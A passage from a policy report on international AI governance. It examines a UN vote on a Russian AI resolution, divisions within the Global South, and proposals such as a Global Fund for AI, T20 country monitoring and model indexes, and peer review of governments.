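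The vote shows that a proposal can win a majority while losing earlier supporters. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence the review of the Global Digital Compact before the substantive discussions had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Most of these governments had supported the panel nine months earlier. The resolution would not bind any developer even if the Assembly adopted it, and the list of sponsors made it easier for Washington to repeat its warning about authoritarian influence.

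### Obstacles inside the Global South

Southern governments disagreed about the draft too. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Mexico also voted in favour but asked for the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue to be respected. Paraguay voted against. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least 50 of them did not vote in favour.

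A joint statement by the group leaves out disagreements like these, and the largest members usually have the most staff to draft it. Zambia's complaint about money for attending a meeting is unlikely to be a priority for India or China. Bąk and colleagues recommend "regionally balanced stewards" for the UN's work on AI. Regional balance would not by itself help Zambia, because a seat reserved for Africa could go to South Africa or Nigeria every time. Small states have good reasons to stay in large blocs, which do much of the drafting and bargaining for them. A bloc could keep doing this work and still let members attach their own statements.

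Some governments also put access to AI before safety or rights, as the consultations for the Dialogue and the Group of 77's silence on human rights suggested. The Russian draft requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, but North Korea co-sponsored it, so the wording is poor evidence of commitment. Donors could attach rights and safety conditions to their funding. Recipients could reasonably resent these as more rules written abroad, but without them a grant for computing power could pay for surveillance.

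Restrictions on civil society make it harder for citizens to contest such choices. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, rated civic space as "repressed" or "closed" in 81 of 198 countries and territories in 2024. India and Kenya, two of the most prominent Southern participants in AI governance, were among them. In India, organisations must register with the government to accept foreign donations. The authorities have cancelled thousands of these registrations, so an Indian group may be unable to accept a foreign travel grant.

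Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a proposed Citizens' Track, whose supporters want hundreds of community assemblies on AI around the world, with "docking points" that feed participants' views into the UN Dialogue and the Geneva summit. This could reach people who will never get a visa. But repressive governments could decide who attends or punish people for what they say.

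### Who would pay and who would be bound

The larger proposals differ most in how much money they need and whose behaviour they would change.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would be bound | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Governments, foundations, development banks and companies, all voluntarily | Recipients, through the terms of their grants | Report submitted, no sign of a fund |
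| T20 monitoring system | Undecided, for a G20 working group to settle | Nobody, though governments would be assessed in public | No sign of adoption |
| T20 transparency and inclusivity index | Not specified | Developers, but only if governments or buyers required it | No sign of adoption |
| Periodic peer review | Not specified | Governments, politically but not legally | No sign of adoption |
| CCG and Global Network Initiative priorities | Mostly hosts and donors | Summit hosts and UN organisers that accept them | Some in use, none compulsory |

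### The Global Fund for AI

The UN advisory body that counted 118 absent countries also recommended a global fund, and governments asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance it. His July 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would help countries in the lowest tier acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. In this classification, a country that reaches the next tier can take part effectively in international talks on AI governance, so the fund is partly a remedy for weak participation.

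The proposed starting amount is $1 billion to $3 billion, to support a group of countries over two to four years. An equal split among the 44 countries the UN then listed as least developed would give each $23 million to $68 million, enough to train officials and rent computing power but far too little to build a frontier model.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide the fund's decisions. Independent panels would assess grant proposals. An advisory group would hear from civil society and small donors, though civil society would have no role beyond giving advice. All contributions and decisions would be public, making the fund more transparent than the AI summits.

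Raising the money is the hardest part. In one option, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions. The report's inspiration is an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency. But that took almost two decades. The charge is also a tax that countries such as France impose on passengers, whereas technology companies could stop donating at any time.

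Other options include bonds backed by donors' future payments, and debt relief for countries that invest in AI instead of repaying. Both require rich governments to commit future money or forgive debt. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes a sharp fall in development aid alongside the UN's financial crisis. By the end of 2025, member states owed a record $1.57 billion to the UN's regular budget (United Nations, *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts*, 2026). Governments that do not pay their compulsory dues are an uncertain source of voluntary donations, and any money they give for AI might come out of health or food aid.

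Existing promises are not a reliable substitute. An African summit announced a $60 billion AI fund in 2025, but the Secretary-General's report warns that several such announcements did not identify a source of money. Even if that fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from recent schemes. The milestone marked as completed on the UN's tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, is only the submission of the report. At the Dialogue a year later, the South Centre (2026) was still asking for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

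### A monitoring system and an index

The T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, published two related proposals during South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025. One, *Transparency for Trust* (Oliveira, Veiga and colleagues, 2025), proposes a Global Governance Monitoring System that would assess how mature, effective and inclusive countries' AI rules are. The system would publish yearly reports, issue alerts about particular harms, and guarantee representation for the Global South.

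Oliveira and colleagues compare the proposed system for scoring countries to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The comparison is misleading because the climate panel summarises science and does not grade governments. The UN's scientific panel on AI already does similar work to the climate panel, and governments accepted it partly because it makes no recommendations. Country scores would be more useful to campaigners who want to embarrass their governments, but it would be much harder to get governments to accept them. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that states may resist monitoring and that disputes over the indicators could become political.

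Their second proposal is an index of AI systems, covering fairness, bias and how well a system handles different cultures and languages. Equal numbers of experts from North and South would design it and test it on large language models. The health ministry could look up a published score for each named model, whereas the safety institutes' report identified models only as "Model A" and "Model B". But Oliveira and colleagues warn of "transparency washing", in which a company advertises its score without changing anything, and of conflict with companies that keep their models proprietary. A single standard could also miss what matters locally. The index would provide little information about dangerous capabilities, so a model could score well and still pose a severe risk.

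Both proposals needed a willing G20. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and took over the presidency the following month.

### Peer review

Bąk and colleagues want the UN Dialogue to adopt a reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. They suggest the UN's Universal Periodic Review as an inspiration, which examines every member state's human rights record every four to five years. The government submits a report, and the UN summarizes both its own findings and evidence from civil society. Other governments then ask questions and make recommendations, which the state can accept or merely note. At the next review, they can ask what the state did about those recommendations.

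Applied to AI, this would let Malawi publicly ask the United States how it supervises its developers and whether it warns other countries about incidents, which no current process allows. It would also put Malawi's own rules under review, and Malawian civil society groups could submit evidence about them.

The review would not be legally binding, and it would examine governments, not companies. A cycle of several years is slow for a technology that changes within months, and small ministries would have another long report to write. The most serious objection is that a powerful state can stay away. The United States did not attend its own human rights review in November 2025, and it is unlikely to be more willing to attend one on AI.

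### The CCG and Global Network Initiative priorities

*From Delhi to Geneva* (Global Network Initiative, 2026), which the two organisations published on 26 February, days after the New Delhi summit, sets out ten priorities for the next meetings. Most concern procedure. Organisers should publish a timetable, keep submissions in one public place, review past commitments and explain how outside contributions affected their decisions. The Global Network Initiative also wants consultations held at events that Southern groups already attend, such as RightsCon and the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa, which would spare many of them a separate trip. The two organisations later submitted proposals to the UN consultation as well.

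Apart from travel support, these measures cost little. It would be especially valuable for the organisers to explain what they did with each main proposal, because outsiders could then trace influence on the text. Governments may resist this for the same reason. Diplomats make concessions more easily in private, and a public account of who blocked what could harden their positions. More consultations would also favour groups with staff to attend them, often the larger ones based in capitals.

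Organisers have followed some of this advice. The UN published the submissions to the first Dialogue, and Switzerland has opened its preparatory consultations to civil society. Neither has promised to explain how each contribution influenced the result.

Outsiders can review past promises without a summit host's permission. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is preparing a report on safety risks and governance gaps across the Global Majority, and plans to have the first full edition ready for the 2027 Geneva summit. The report could list what each company has published since New Delhi, and companies that had published nothing would have to explain why to the summit's attendees.
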